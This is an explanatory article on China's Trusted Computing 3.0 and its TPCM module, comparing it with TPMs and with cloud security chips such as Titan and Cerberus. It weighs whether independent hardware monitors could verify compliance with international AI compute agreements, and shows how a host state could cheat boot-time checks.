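# China's Trusted Computing 3.0 as a precedent for independent monitors of AI hardware

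## Roots of trust and the problem of checking a rival's computers

Trusted Computing 3.0 is a Chinese doctrine of computer security whose leading figure is the academician Shen Changxiang. It calls for a separate module inside each computer that starts before the main processor, checks the software the processor is about to run, and can stop it. The doctrine is meant to protect China's own machines. It may also matter for international agreements on artificial intelligence, since a state that already wants an independent monitor in its computers might find it easier to accept one under a treaty.

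Suppose two rival states agree not to train any AI model beyond a set amount of computation until it has passed certain safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state that holds back alone may put itself at a strategic disadvantage, so it may refuse to hold back unless it can check on the other. Inspectors could learn a good deal by reading all the code and models in a data centre, but these are what a state and its companies most want to keep secret. One alternative is a device in the data centre that observes what the computers do and reports only whether they are keeping to the rules.

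The host state is the state whose data centre the device monitors, and the verifying state is the one that relies on the device's findings. In a real agreement each side would probably play both roles, but it is simpler to consider one data centre at a time. The host state must be willing to let the device in, and the verifying state must be able to believe its reports. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee the other. A device that the host state designed, built and maintained alone would be easy for the host to accept but nearly worthless as evidence.

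### From a fingerprint to a chain of trust

A single server can show how a computer produces evidence about itself. Suppose the host state has promised that this server will run only an agreed operating system, one that logs every training job. When the server powers on, four pieces of code run in turn. A short, fixed program in read-only memory starts the firmware. The firmware sets up the memory and disks, then starts the bootloader, which finds and starts the operating system. The verifying state has copies of the agreed versions and needs to learn from abroad whether those are the versions that ran.

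The comparison uses a hash function, written H, which turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, often 256 bits. This number, called the file's hash, serves as a short fingerprint of the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives an unrelated one. Some different files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than 256-bit numbers. But with a sound hash function, there is no practical way to find two such files, or to build a file that produces a hash chosen in advance.

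In trusted computing, "measurement" means computing a hash of code or data, a usage that Martin (2008) admits is unusual in *The ten-page introduction to Trusted Computing*. The measurements of the agreed firmware, bootloader and operating system are labelled *f*, *b* and *k* here. A measurement identifies code but doesn't show whether it is safe. Martin notes that two sequences of instructions can behave identically on every input and still have different hashes, so a harmless update changes the measurement, as sabotage does. Somebody therefore has to keep a list of approved hashes, or baseline values, and revise it with every patch.

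In a measured boot, as Martin describes it, each program measures the next one, stores the result in a safe place, and only then hands over control. The fixed program measures the firmware and starts it, the firmware does the same for the bootloader, and the bootloader does the same for the operating system. This sequence is called the chain of trust, and its strength is that it measures each program before that program can interfere. If an engineer has swapped in an altered bootloader, the firmware measures it while it is still inert data on a disk.

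Nothing measures the fixed program at the start. If that program were malicious, it could record *f* whatever the firmware really was, and no later check would expose it. A component that everyone has to assume is correct for this reason is called a root of trust. Martin's ideal is a root permanently burned into silicon. In an ordinary computer, though, the main processor runs this first code, so the machine being checked performs the first check on itself. Trusted Computing 3.0 gives that job to a module that is already running before the processor starts.

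### What the TPM stores, and why nobody can reorder it

The "safe place" in most computers is a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. Its specification comes from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that says more than a billion devices contain its technologies. The latest version of the group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, from March 2026, adds signing keys meant to withstand attack by quantum computers. Martin suggests thinking of the TPM as a smartcard soldered to the motherboard. Like a smartcard, it waits for requests. It receives measurements that other components send to it and does not inspect the firmware itself.

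It keeps them in platform configuration registers, or PCRs. Software can read a register but cannot write a value of its choice into it. Apart from a reset, the only change the chip allows is an operation named "extend":

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

The two bars mean "joined end to end". The chip takes the old contents of the register, attaches the new measurement, hashes the whole, and keeps the result. On the example server the register starts at zero, and a clean boot takes it through three values:

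P1 = H(0 || f)

P2 = H(P1 || b)

P3 = H(P2 || k)

The single number P3 represents the entire sequence. Osborn and Challener (2013) describe a register as representing a unique sequence of extensions, assuming the hash function never gives two inputs the same output. Extending the register with the same three measurements in another order produces a different final value, because the first step gives H(0 || b) instead of H(0 || f) and each later step depends on the result of the one before.

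Now suppose the engineer installs an altered bootloader, with measurement *b′*, that will load an operating system which leaves some training jobs out of the log. The unaltered firmware extends the register with *b′* before the altered bootloader runs, so the register holds Q2 = H(P1 || b′). The altered bootloader can then load the altered operating system but send the chip *k*, the measurement of the agreed one. That gives H(Q2 || k), which is still not P3. To make the register match, the bootloader would have to send some value *x* for which H(Q2 || x) = P3. The hash function has no shortcut for finding *x*, and guessing would take about 2^256 attempts. The bootloader also can't remove *b′* from the register, because the chip has no operation that reverses an extension.

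All this depends on the register returning to zero only when the whole machine restarts. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026), a study of how operating systems use the chip, cites demonstrations that an attacker can reset some separate TPM chips while the rest of the computer keeps running. The attacker can then feed *f*, *b* and *k* into the empty register in the right order and obtain the correct P3 without breaking the mathematics. The attack requires physical access to the board. This matters a great deal for a treaty because the host state always has that access, while someone who steals an office worker's laptop may have it for only an hour.

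### Signatures and attestation

The verifying state can use a correct register value only if it can trust the copy it receives. A digital signature makes that possible. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a number for a particular message, and anyone can test that number against the public key. Nobody can produce a number that passes without the private key. A TPM keeps its private keys inside the chip, and its manufacturer normally supplies a certificate stating that a given public key belongs to a genuine TPM.

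Attestation gives an outside party a signed report of what a machine has measured. For the example server, the verifying state would first send a fresh random number so that the host can't replay an earlier good answer. The TPM signs its register values together with that number, and the server returns the result with a log of each measurement and the component it came from. According to Lacko and Švenda, the recipient then checks that the signature traces back to a manufacturer it trusts, that the entries in the log match the hashes of known components, and that recalculating all the extensions in the log produces the signed value. The log can sit in ordinary unprotected memory because, if the host deletes the entry for *b′*, the recalculation no longer produces the signed value.

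That procedure shows that the log matches the register, but not that the boot process measured everything it should have. Lacko and Švenda tested this by intercepting all the traffic between virtual machines and a software TPM, using versions from 2020 to 2025 of Linux systems that run systemd, the program that starts most other services. They found undocumented changes in behaviour and no common pattern of use. On some systems with encrypted disks, measurements were too inconsistent for reliable attestation. These were ordinary faults in software that its developers want to work. A host state that wanted to cheat could look for similar gaps or create them.

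### Recording a bad state and preventing one

The TPM records the altered bootloader but does not stop it from running. Its design allows a machine to enter any state, including a bad one, as long as the machine reports that state accurately and someone else decides what to do. Lacko and Švenda contrast this "Measured Boot" with "Verified Boot", in which a trusted component checks the signature on each piece of code against keys built into the machine and usually halts if the check fails. Under Verified Boot, the example server would refuse to start, and an administrator would have to find out why. Under Measured Boot, it would start normally and could train any model its operator chose, although its register would hold the wrong value.

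A TPM does have some indirect power over the machine. Martin describes "sealing", in which the chip decrypts a piece of data only while its registers hold specified values. If the host had sealed a model's files to P3, the doctored server could not open them, but it could still run anything else.

In an agreement between states, asking for evidence is very different from asking for control. With a record alone, a verifying state can protest, demand an inspection, or leave the agreement. A monitor that can halt the server also gives power over it to whoever writes the list of approved software, and a host state will care very much who that is. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification mechanisms that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Trusted Computing 3.0 is built around prevention, so it raises this issue more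 sharply than the TPM does.

### Why each state fears the other's hardware

A bank that checks its own laptops by attestation can choose a chip supplier it trusts, but two rival states may have no supplier they both trust. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, identifies the private key embedded in the hardware as the crux of remote attestation. The results are robust if that key is safe, and everything built on them depends on the same condition. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), describes how this condition could fail for trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that also issue attestations. It observes that nothing in the protocol stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid attestations for a fake environment.

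If the host state made the monitoring chip, the verifying state might receive false reports with valid signatures. A foreign-made chip would worry the host state because it would sit next to the state's most valuable models. A hidden function could shut down the servers in a crisis or leak the models, perhaps by varying the timing of messages that look harmless.

Opening the chip does not resolve this. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and according to Harack and colleagues no known technique can image them all without destroying the chip. Nor can anyone prove that two chips are identical, so a state could take dozens apart, find nothing, and still not know whether the next one had been altered. Random sampling helps when a cheat would need to alter many chips, but much less when one is enough, which is close to the situation with a monitor guarding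 a whole data centre. Inspectors can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features, but such chips are likely to be slower.

The alternative is to watch the chip being made, but leading designers and foundries depend on trade secrets, and their governments would resist letting a rival into the factory. Even full access might not be enough. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) traces the possible attacks from design through fabrication and finds no single countermeasure that gives sufficient protection. The attacks include malicious circuit blocks bought from third parties, changes to the chemical doping of the silicon, and the substitution of a different chip inside the finished package. Software updates cannot repair any of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives this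 problem as a reason for designing a data-centre monitor in which no single processor needs the trust of both sides.

Nuclear inspectors have long had names for the two checks that monitoring equipment must pass. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) uses "certification" for the host state's check that a monitor is safe to admit, above all that it will not reveal secrets, and "authentication" for the verifying state's check that the monitor and its data truthfully reflect what is there.

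## A module that starts before the processor and can stop it

Chinese writers call Trusted Computing 3.0 "active" and the TPM "passive". The distinction covers three properties, and a security module can have some without the others. The module may start before the main processor has executed anything. It may take its own measurements, reading the code and computing the hash itself instead of accepting a hash from the host. It may also be able to act on the result, for instance by keeping the processor switched off.

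Ordinary computers already contain parts with some of these properties. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, notes that the small controller that manages a notebook's keyboard and battery is typically the first device on the board to execute code. It can also hold the main processor back until the controller is ready, but it need not measure anything. A TPM on its own has none of the three properties, because it acts only in response to commands from code running elsewhere on the machine. McCune and Altherr (2017), in *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement*, a paper on Google's Titan security chip, call functions that work this way passive.

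The central device in Trusted Computing 3.0 is the Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM). Its Chinese standard, GB/T 40650, lists "active measurement" and "active control" among its functions and requires it to be the first component in the machine to gain the right to execute. The Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance's *基于BMC的TPCM技术规范* (2025), a technical specification for one type of TPCM, repeats both provisions. As specified, the TPCM therefore has all three properties.

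### Shen's three periods and his complaint about the TPM

*The Strategy of TC 3.0* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) divides the history of trusted computing into three periods. In Trusted Computing 1.0, engineers used fault-finding and redundant backups to keep a machine working when parts of it failed. Trusted Computing 2.0 arrived with the Trusted Computing Group's first TPM standard, which made a hardware chip the root of trust and protected individual computers through measurement, secure storage and reports. In Trusted Computing 3.0, a protection system runs in parallel with the computing system, and measures and controls the whole process without human intervention. The paper compares this protection system to the body's immune system, which tells "self" from "non-self" as it works, and cites a 2007 article by Shen for the "actively immune" model.

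"Trusted Computing 2.0", the second period in Shen's history, is easy to confuse with "TPM 2.0", a version of the Trusted Computing Group's specification. A new server with the latest TPM 2.0 chip still belongs to the second period if the chip only stores what other components send it. The history comes from advocates of its final period, and the Trusted Computing Group's members would be unlikely to describe their own work as a stage that China has moved beyond.

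Shen and colleagues object that the designers of the second period did not consider security at the level of the computer's architecture, which makes active defence difficult to achieve. An early paper on the TPCM, *一种新的可信平台控制模块设计方案* (*A Novel Design of Trusted Platform Control Module*), makes the complaint in engineering terms. It describes the TPM as a subordinate device and says that the code which takes the first measurement sits in the computer's firmware (the BIOS), where an attacker might tamper with it. It proposes moving that code into the security chip, starting the chip before the processor, and building the chain of trust from there.

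The proposal has changed little since. *基于TPCM可信根的双体系可信终端计算架构* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Shen co-authored, traces the problem to the von Neumann design used in nearly all modern computers. That design predates hostile networks and has no independent component for protection. In the paper's proposed architecture, the TPCM receives power first, measures the environment in which the processor will run, and controls the processor's power and the initial settings of other devices.

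### From power-on to the release of the processor

Many servers already contain a suitable place for such a module. The baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small computer that manages a server's power and hardware. It has its own processor and power supply, and it is usually the first part of the server to start. The Zhongguancun alliance's specification, in force since July 2025, puts the TPCM on a separate core inside the BMC chip. Huawei sells a version for its Kunpeng servers, which Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* describes. Taken together, the two documents give the following order:

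1. Power reaches the BMC while the main processor stays off. The TPCM starts from a hardware root of trust.
2. The module's own firmware goes through a protected start. The module then checks the rest of the BMC's software, including its bootloader and operating system.
3. The module reads the server's firmware from the flash chip, a memory chip that keeps its contents without power.
4. It computes the hash of what it has read.
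5. It compares the hash with the baseline value for the approved firmware.
6. If the two match, the main processor starts and runs the firmware.

The self-check in the second step has to begin somewhere, so the design still needs a root of trust, which the TPCM moves from the host's firmware into separate hardware. Once the firmware is running, the module checks the bootloader and operating system using software agents inside the host.

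Huawei says that the BMC and the processor start hundreds of milliseconds apart, and that its design prevents an attacker from using this interval to plant something before the machine boots.

The circuit board has to enforce the startup order, because otherwise the processor could start early. *TPCM authentication trusted starting method and device based on X86 platform* (Ma, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese patent application, describes how this can work on a board with an Intel-type processor. The board has two controls. One is the circuit that supplies power to the processor's cores. The other is an electronic switch that connects the flash chip to either the TPCM or the processor.

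When someone turns the machine on, the switch at first connects the flash chip only to the TPCM. The processor has no power, so it can't run code or interfere while the TPCM reads the firmware. If the firmware passes the check, the TPCM signals the power circuit to start the processor, and the board changes the switch so that the processor can load the firmware. If the firmware fails, the TPCM doesn't send the signal. Even if someone powered the processor another way, it couldn't load the firmware because it would still be disconnected from the flash chip.

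In the application by Ma and colleagues, the check works less well on a restart than at power-on, because the processor keeps its power and its connection to the flash chip. The processor reads at least part of the firmware, carries out some initial steps, and pauses at a preset point. The switch turns back to the TPCM for a new check only after that pause, so the processor runs some code before the module has measured it. If the instruction to pause is part of that code, an attacker who had rewritten the flash chip since the last full power-on could leave it out. This situation can arise often, because an operator can restart a server at any time. The Zhongguancun alliance's specification is stricter for its BMC-based design. When the computing side of the server resets by itself, the module must measure the firmware again before that side runs.

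Ma and colleagues needed extra circuitry because ordinary Intel-type boards are not designed for a TPCM. These boards generally have a security chip that follows the international TPM standard, but no circuit that lets an outside module control the boot order and no switchable path to the flash chip. Some boards built for Chinese processors reserve an interface for a TPCM. openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module*, part of the documentation for a Chinese version of Linux, says that a TPCM can be a plug-in card, a chip, or a block of circuitry inside a larger chip. However, a card can start first only if the board gives it control over the processor. The openEuler page lists only one supported server, Huawei's TaiShan 200, with one model of BMC card. Anyone adding such a monitor to servers already installed in a data centre would face the same problem.

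### One altered firmware image under both designs

After a clean boot, the example server's TPM register holds P3. Suppose an engineer working for the host state replaces the agreed firmware, which has measurement *f*, with a version that hides some training jobs and has measurement *f′*.

With a TPM, the outcome depends on where the first measuring code is stored. If it is in read-only memory that the engineer can't change, it measures the new firmware correctly. As with the altered bootloader, the server still starts, but the register's final value is no longer P3, and the verifying state will see this when it next asks for an attestation.

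The early TPCM paper identifies a weakness in a different arrangement, in which the first measuring code is part of the rewritable firmware. Here the engineer replaces that code too. The new code sends the TPM the old value *f*, whatever the flash chip contains. The TPM computes H(0 || f), which is P1, and the unaltered bootloader and operating system bring the register to P3, as on a clean machine. The TPM then signs P3. The TPM has worked correctly, but the verifying state receives a genuine signature on a value that does not match the firmware that ran.

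A TPCM reads the flash chip directly. It computes *f′*, compares it with the baseline value *f*, and leaves the processor off because the two differ. The altered code never runs, so it cannot send a false measurement.

The engineer would have to change the flash chip after the check, tamper with the TPCM, or get *f′* onto the list of baseline values. The last is by far the easiest for a host state. In Trusted Computing 3.0, a central platform called the trusted management centre sets the baseline values. If the host state runs that platform, it can approve *f′* like any other update, and the server will start normally. A TPCM under the host's control protects the host against intruders and disobedient staff, but the verifying state also needs to know which values are on the list and to receive a report it can believe, and stopping a server from starting provides neither.

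### What the module can do after a failed check

The TPCM can keep the processor off only before the machine starts. Huawei says that on its Kunpeng servers the TPCM can also stop an abnormal process, block a suspicious module from loading, disable a compromised processor core, or force the whole server to reboot. These responses are for cases where someone loads an unauthorised component, a program's behaviour violates a security policy, or software does not match a list of trusted programs.

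These responses depend on the suspect machine to different degrees. Stopping a process or blocking a module requires something to act inside the operating system, and in the Zhongguancun alliance's specification the protection software uses an agent there. An attacker with full control of the operating system might be able to disable that agent. A forced reboot doesn't need the agent, because the BMC controls the server's power. But it is the least targeted of these responses, and in the middle of a large training run it could interrupt work across many other servers.

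A module that can stop the processor may not be set to do so. openUBMC's *TpcmService*, the July 2026 documentation for a management interface in BMC software, lists a switch that turns measurement on or off and a setting for the response to a failed firmware check. The interface can change both, as well as the address of the trusted management centre. An operator could presumably have good reasons to relax the response. A hospital, for example, may prefer a server with suspicious firmware to no server. But with a mild enough setting, a TPCM does little more than record the results of its checks, and turning measurement off stops even that. A state that relied on such a module for verification would need proof of the module's settings as well as its findings.

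### Google, Microsoft and Alibaba also start first

Some of the largest data-centre operators in both countries have built modules of this kind, so the TPCM is a weaker precedent for a distinctly Chinese approach than it would be if only Chinese engineers had built them.

Google designed its earliest Titan chips in 2014. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, Titan holds the processor in reset, so it executes nothing, while Titan runs code from its own read-only memory. Titan tests its memory for tampering and verifies its own firmware. It then verifies the host's firmware, blocking access to the flash chip until that check succeeds. It then releases the processor, completing a sequence nearly identical to the TPCM's.

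Unlike the switch that Ma and colleagues propose, Titan sits permanently between the flash chip and the device that boots from it, so every read of the firmware passes through it. McCune and Altherr add that Titan can put the board into reset at any time and hold it there. They contrast this with a TPM, which "sits on the side" and which an attacker can bypass until the machine needs the keys inside it. Because the flash connection was never meant to have a device in the middle, they had to run it more slowly, and the first reading of the firmware took longer.

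Cerberus is Microsoft's chip for its Azure cloud. SiliconANGLE (2017) quoted Microsoft describing it as a microcontroller that intercepts and continuously measures the host's access to the flash chip. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* explains that the chip checks firmware against a list of authorised versions and sends its measurements to a central service, which decides whether the server may join the fleet. Cerberus can enforce as well as report, but not in every case. A change to the code of *Project Cerberus* (2020) lets a machine boot in "bypass mode" if the chip does not support the type of flash memory installed.

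Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, uses a module it calls a platform root of trust. Alibaba Cloud's *Overview of security capabilities* contrasts this module with "traditional passive recording methods", wording very close to that of Trusted Computing 3.0. According to Alibaba Cloud's account of the underlying chip, the module starts while both the BMC and the main processor are in reset, and checks the firmware of both. If either check fails, it restores a clean copy from protected storage. Alibaba has put the module on servers with Intel and AMD processors. Its chip also performs the functions of a TPM and uses a Trusted Computing Group scheme for device identity, so Alibaba has combined active control with the international standards that Shen places in the previous period.

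NIST's guidelines set out what a resilient machine should do without requiring a particular chip. NIST says the final version, published in 2018, covers protecting against unauthorised changes, detecting those that occur, and recovering securely. In Regenscheid's draft, a device that claims to detect corruption must check its firmware before running it and be able to start a recovery. It may do this itself or rely on another device. A TPCM or Titan could be that other device.

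A dynamic root of trust instead begins after the machine has started, when software calls a special instruction on an Intel or AMD processor. The processor sets aside the state left by earlier code, measures a small new program, records the result in TPM registers that ordinary software can't reset, and runs the program in a protected environment. The user therefore doesn't have to trust everything that ran during the boot. But the processor's own hardware carries out these steps, and only when software calls the instruction.

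| Design | Starts before the main processor | Measures the code itself | Can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM alone | No | No, other components send it hashes | Only by refusing to release keys or data |
| TPCM | Yes, with a gap at restart in one design | Yes, for the firmware | Keeps the processor off, stops processes, forces a reboot |
| Google Titan | Yes | Yes, for the firmware | Blocks the flash chip, holds the board in reset |
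| Microsoft Cerberus | Checks the flash chip before normal boot | Yes, for the firmware | Enforces secure boot, with a bypass for unsupported flash |
| Alibaba's platform root of trust | Yes | Yes, for the firmware | Prevents the boot, restores a clean copy |
| NIST guidelines | Require a check before the code runs, but no separate chip | By the device or by another one | Require the ability to start recovery |
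| Dynamic root of trust | No, it begins after the boot | Yes, through the processor | Can refuse to launch the new program |

### Comparing a platform with a chip

Much of the contrast between the "active" TPCM and the "passive" TPM comes from comparing a complete design with a single chip. The TPCM is part of a design that includes power circuits, protection software and a central management platform. The TPM is one chip, which manufacturers combine with other parts that perform some of the functions it lacks.

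The early TPCM paper identified a real weakness, but it is specific to certain machines and does not follow from using a TPM. Huawei's Kunpeng servers, for example, support an ordinary boot with a TPM as well as the TPCM version. In the TPM mode, as Huawei describes it, a hardware-protected root of trust inside the processor first verifies the firmware's signature and measures the firmware, and the measurement goes into the TPM. The first measuring code is therefore not in the rewritable firmware. Intel has a similar mechanism. 9esec's *Hardware assisted root of trust mechanism and coreboot internals* explains that a fuse, which the manufacturer can set only once, holds the hash of a public key that anchors a series of checks on the first block of firmware. Microsoft's *Firmware attack surface reduction* says that the roots of trust for this early check typically lie in unchangeable hardware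 or read-only memory. On machines like these, the engineer's trick of sending *f* in place of *f′* would fail.

Chinese manufacturers don't use the word "active" consistently either. *浪潮服务器安全技术白皮书*, a security white paper from the large server maker Inspur, uses it for BIOS measurement on machines whose root of trust is a TPM 2.0 chip or its Chinese equivalent.

The TPCM's separation from the processor does set it apart from Intel's mechanism, in which the company that makes the processor also controls the root of trust. McCune and Altherr complain that such features are opaque, tie the user to one manufacturer, and leave out other firmware in the server, such as the BMC's. They wanted a physically separate chip with a root of trust that its owner could understand and control. Shen and colleagues want much the same for China, and are also concerned that the processor's manufacturer may be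 foreign. This separation is the most useful part of the TPCM idea for a monitoring agreement, because a separate module can in principle come from someone other than the maker or owner of the machine it monitors.

None of the cloud companies has gone that far. Google signs Titan's firmware, a Microsoft authority certifies each Cerberus chip, and Alibaba signs the code for its own module. Each company uses the module to protect machines it already owns against intruders, careless suppliers and its own staff. A Chinese operator that accepts a domestic TPCM is in a similar position. These examples are good evidence that operators will let a separate device control whether a server can start, but they provide very little evidence about whether an operator would let a rival's device do it.

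The modules also recognise good firmware differently. The TPCM compares a hash with a list of baseline values, whereas Titan checks a digital signature and accepts a new version as soon as the key holder signs it. Signatures are more convenient for an operator with a large fleet, but a verifying state would probably prefer the list, since it could examine each version before agreeing to add it.

Trusted Computing 3.0 also aims to check more of the machine while it runs. Titan checks the boot firmware directly, but for later stages Google Cloud says that the host can capture the measurements and send them to Titan, as it would with a TPM. Alibaba's module keeps protecting the flash chips and other hardware while the server runs. The TPCM's designers want it to check the operating system and individual programs as well, and to stop them when necessary. This is much more ambitious than checking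 a firmware image before the power comes on, and it requires the protection system to work alongside the host for as long as the server runs.

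## Two systems inside one server

A protection system that runs continuously alongside the host needs its own processor, memory and software. A Trusted Computing 3.0 server therefore contains two computers, a computing component that does the user's work and a protection component that checks it. The national TPCM standard, GB/T 40650 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Information security technology*, 2021), defines the module as hardware, software and firmware connected in parallel with those of the computing component.

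The Zhongguancun alliance's specification for BMC-based modules (T/ZTCIA 005—2025) sets out how to arrange the two halves in a server. Ten organisations drafted it, including Huawei, the server maker Inspur and the processor designer Phytium. All three sell products in this field, so the document is not neutral, but it is a good guide to what manufacturers think they can build.

### One-way access

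The specification's central rule is that the protection component can access all the resources of the computing component, but the computing component can't directly access those of the protection component. The two may communicate only over a secure channel.

If an intruder takes full control of the operating system on the example server, they can switch off ordinary security software or feed it false information, because that software runs under the operating system. Under the alliance's rule, the baseline values and policies are kept in storage that the operating system can't access directly. The intruder can still send messages to the protection component but can't rewrite its list of approved software.

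According to a Chinese patent on this two-part structure, summarised in PatSnap's *Trusted computing platform of a computing and protection parallel double-system structure*, the protection side should not depend on the computing side for its own security. The patent's criticism that a TPM's security depends completely on the host is overstated, because the host chooses which measurements to send but can't rewrite the TPM's registers or read out its private keys.

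The architecture puts almost no limit on what the module can read from the host. The specification requires a bus connection through which the module can reach the host's memory, firmware, and input and output devices. On a server used for AI, the memory may hold training data or parts of a valuable model. An operator may not mind its own module reading these, but the state hosting the server would object strongly if a rival had supplied the module. A TPCM used as a treaty monitor would therefore need strict limits on what information leaves it.

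The specification is less exact about the secure channel. An optional appendix shows how to carry messages between the two halves over IPMI, a common protocol for managing servers. The sample request has fields for a file's type, hash and version, but none reserved for a signature. A manufacturer could protect the channel in some other way, so two products could both follow the appendix and differ considerably in how well they resist forged messages.

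### The parts and their connections

The alliance treats three parts together as the root of trust:

- The TPCM starts each check, fetches the data, stores policies and carries out any control action. It also does the calculations that don't involve cryptography.
- The Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) supplies the cryptography and has its own protected storage. The algorithms for measurement must comply with the rules of China's cryptography authorities.
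- The Trusted Software Base (TSB) applies the policies to the data that the TPCM passes to it.

According to openEuler, the TPCM has its own processor, memory and operating system, and the TSB runs on them. In this respect, the TPCM is much more like a small computer than a TPM is.

Other parts of the system are outside the root of trust. The TSB has agents in the host's firmware, bootloader and operating system, which carry out its decisions and supply it with material to check. The trusted management centre, which sets the policies and baseline values, is normally a separate platform that serves many machines. The specification gives the centre a physical management interface to the TPCM, over a network or bus, so its instructions need not pass through the host's operating system.

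When a program is about to start on the example server, the agent in the operating system intercepts the launch and sends information about the program to the TPCM, which passes it to the TSB. The TSB checks this information against the policy and baseline values from the management centre, using the TCM for the cryptography. The result goes back to the agent, which allows or blocks the program, and the TPCM can report the event to the management centre.

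Several companies may supply these parts. In openEuler's version, a third party provides the management centre, and a company called HTTC provides the agent in the operating system. A buyer can therefore know who made the TPCM's hardware without knowing who wrote the software that gathers its data or who chose its policies.

GB/T 40650 also defines a disabled state in which the module executes only queries and the command to enable it, so even a correctly installed TPCM may not be checking anything.

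### Five places to put the module

The Chinese standards describe a set of functions, and manufacturers have put those functions in very different places.

A plug-in card has its own chips and can come from a different company than the rest of the server. It is also the easiest form to inspect, replace or remove. China already has a market for simpler security cards. Lenovo's *Enable TPM/TCM*, a page from a server manual, says that customers in mainland China can't have an integrated TPM but can install an adapter card with a TCM or a TPM. These cards don't control the machine as a TPCM does, but they show that a manufacturer can sell one server design in several countries and leave a socket for a security module that varies by country.

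A separate chip soldered to the board is harder to remove. Huang and colleagues propose an architecture in which such a chip controls the processor's power. But a soldered chip still relies on the board around it. In the patent application by Ma and colleagues, the TPCM begins each check only after a circuit on the board sends it a reset signal. Someone who altered that circuit could interfere with the check without touching the chip.

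Some manufacturers put the module inside the main processor. In 2024 the developers of openEuler's version of Linux added support for processors from the Chinese company Hygon. openEuler's *Support Trusted computing(TC) feature for hygon CPU* lists a TPM, a TCM, a TPCM and Hygon's private measurement module, all inside the processor. The drivers for the TPM and the TCM send commands to the same security processor. Hygon's customers get support for the international and Chinese standards without buying another part, but to replace any of these modules they would have to replace the whole processor.

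Other designs use a core in the BMC, as the alliance's specification does, or run the TPCM as software on the main processor. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe a software version for a Phytium chip in *TeTPCM*. They argue that the need to modify hardware has greatly limited the use of trusted computing on boards and separate chips. Their TPCM runs in the processor's trusted execution environment, a protected area, and needs no additional hardware.

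Phytium's white paper *从端到云* (2020) recommends making this division on a four-core processor by reserving one core for the protected area and leaving three for the user's operating system. The two sides exchange messages through shared memory and software interrupts, which are signals that make a core stop and handle a request. For customers who care more about speed, Phytium describes a TPM-based version in which the processor switches between protected and ordinary work, so no core has to be reserved.

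Running on the main processor can improve performance. Wang and Wang (2025), in *面向RISC-V平台的安全高效固件可信平台模块设计与实现*, built a TPM in firmware for RISC-V, an open processor design, and found it significantly faster on most TPM commands. However, they isolated it using the processor's own memory protection, so a flaw in that protection could expose the module along with everything else.

The table compares what each form typically shares with the computing component.

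| Form of TPCM | Silicon | Maker | Power | Firmware supplier | Update channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in card | Separate | Can differ | Server's supply, through the slot | Usually the card's maker | Can be separate |
| Separate chip | Separate, on the same board | Can differ from the processor's maker | Circuits on the host's board | Usually the chip's maker | Can be separate, but may run through the board |
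| Dedicated core in the BMC | Separate from the processor, shared with the BMC | Can differ, but the same on Kunpeng servers | BMC's own supply | Usually the BMC's maker | BMC firmware updates |
| Block inside the processor | Same chip | Same | Shared | Processor's maker | Processor or server firmware updates |
| Software in a protected area | Same chip | Same for the hardware | Shared | Can be another company | Usually server firmware updates |

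A TPCM can also go inside a storage drive. In *基于安全固态硬盘的TPCM关键技术研究及实现*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) put one in the controller chip of a solid-state drive and use it to check the motherboard, firmware, attached devices and the machine's network address. They present this as cheaper and easier to deploy than existing TPCM cards. Drives are easy to install, but operators also replace them routinely, which would complicate any rule that the monitor must stay in place.

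### What "separate" can mean

All of these modules are separate from the host in some sense. The word covers three properties that protect against different opponents.

Logical separation means that the machine enforces rules about which software can reach which memory and devices. Phytium's protected core is separated in this way. This separation can stop an intruder who controls the operating system, as long as the hardware enforcing the rules has no exploitable flaw.

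Physical separation means that the module has its own chip and circuits, so a design flaw in the main processor is less likely to give an attacker control of the module. The separation can be partial, because a module with its own chip may still use the host's board, power supply and flash memory. Phytium uses the term loosely when it describes its reserved cores as "physically isolated", since they are on the same chip as the user's cores.

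Supply-chain separation means different organisations design, make and update the module and the host. It protects against a supplier that is dishonest or acting under government orders. No arrangement of circuits can provide this protection, because a company that makes both chips can put matching back doors in them even if they have separate power supplies.

A module can have either of the last two properties without the other. Two chips from one company are physically separate but come from the same source. Software from an outside company, running in the host processor's protected area, has a different supplier but depends on the host's silicon to protect it from tampering. For a treaty monitor, the second arrangement would serve the verifying state poorly, because the processor's maker could build in a way to read or change the software even if the verifying state wrote all of it.

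The same concern has come up outside China, though there it is more about companies than governments. CNCF (2025), a foundation for open-source cloud software, points out that protected computing on Intel and AMD processors ties attestation to the processor's vendor. It asks whether a customer could partly separate the root of trust from that vendor and keep the protection. *CCxTrust* (2024) argues that relying on a single hardware root of trust limits users' confidence in cloud services, and proposes combining the processor's protected environment with a TPM. Using two roots from different suppliers would make it harder for a single dishonest company to produce convincing false evidence, but this advantage disappears if both suppliers answer to the host state.

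### Huawei on both sides of the boundary

It is unclear whether the two systems in Huawei's Kunpeng servers should count as separate, because Huawei develops both the main processor and the BMC chip that contains the TPCM. Huawei's *Kunpeng Trusted Computing Architecture* nevertheless says the design "naturally implements physical isolation".

The main processor and the TPCM can fairly be described as two systems because they are on different chips. Huawei also separates the network for managing servers from the one that carries users' work. An attacker who controls the host's operating system would have to cross a hardware boundary to reach the TPCM.

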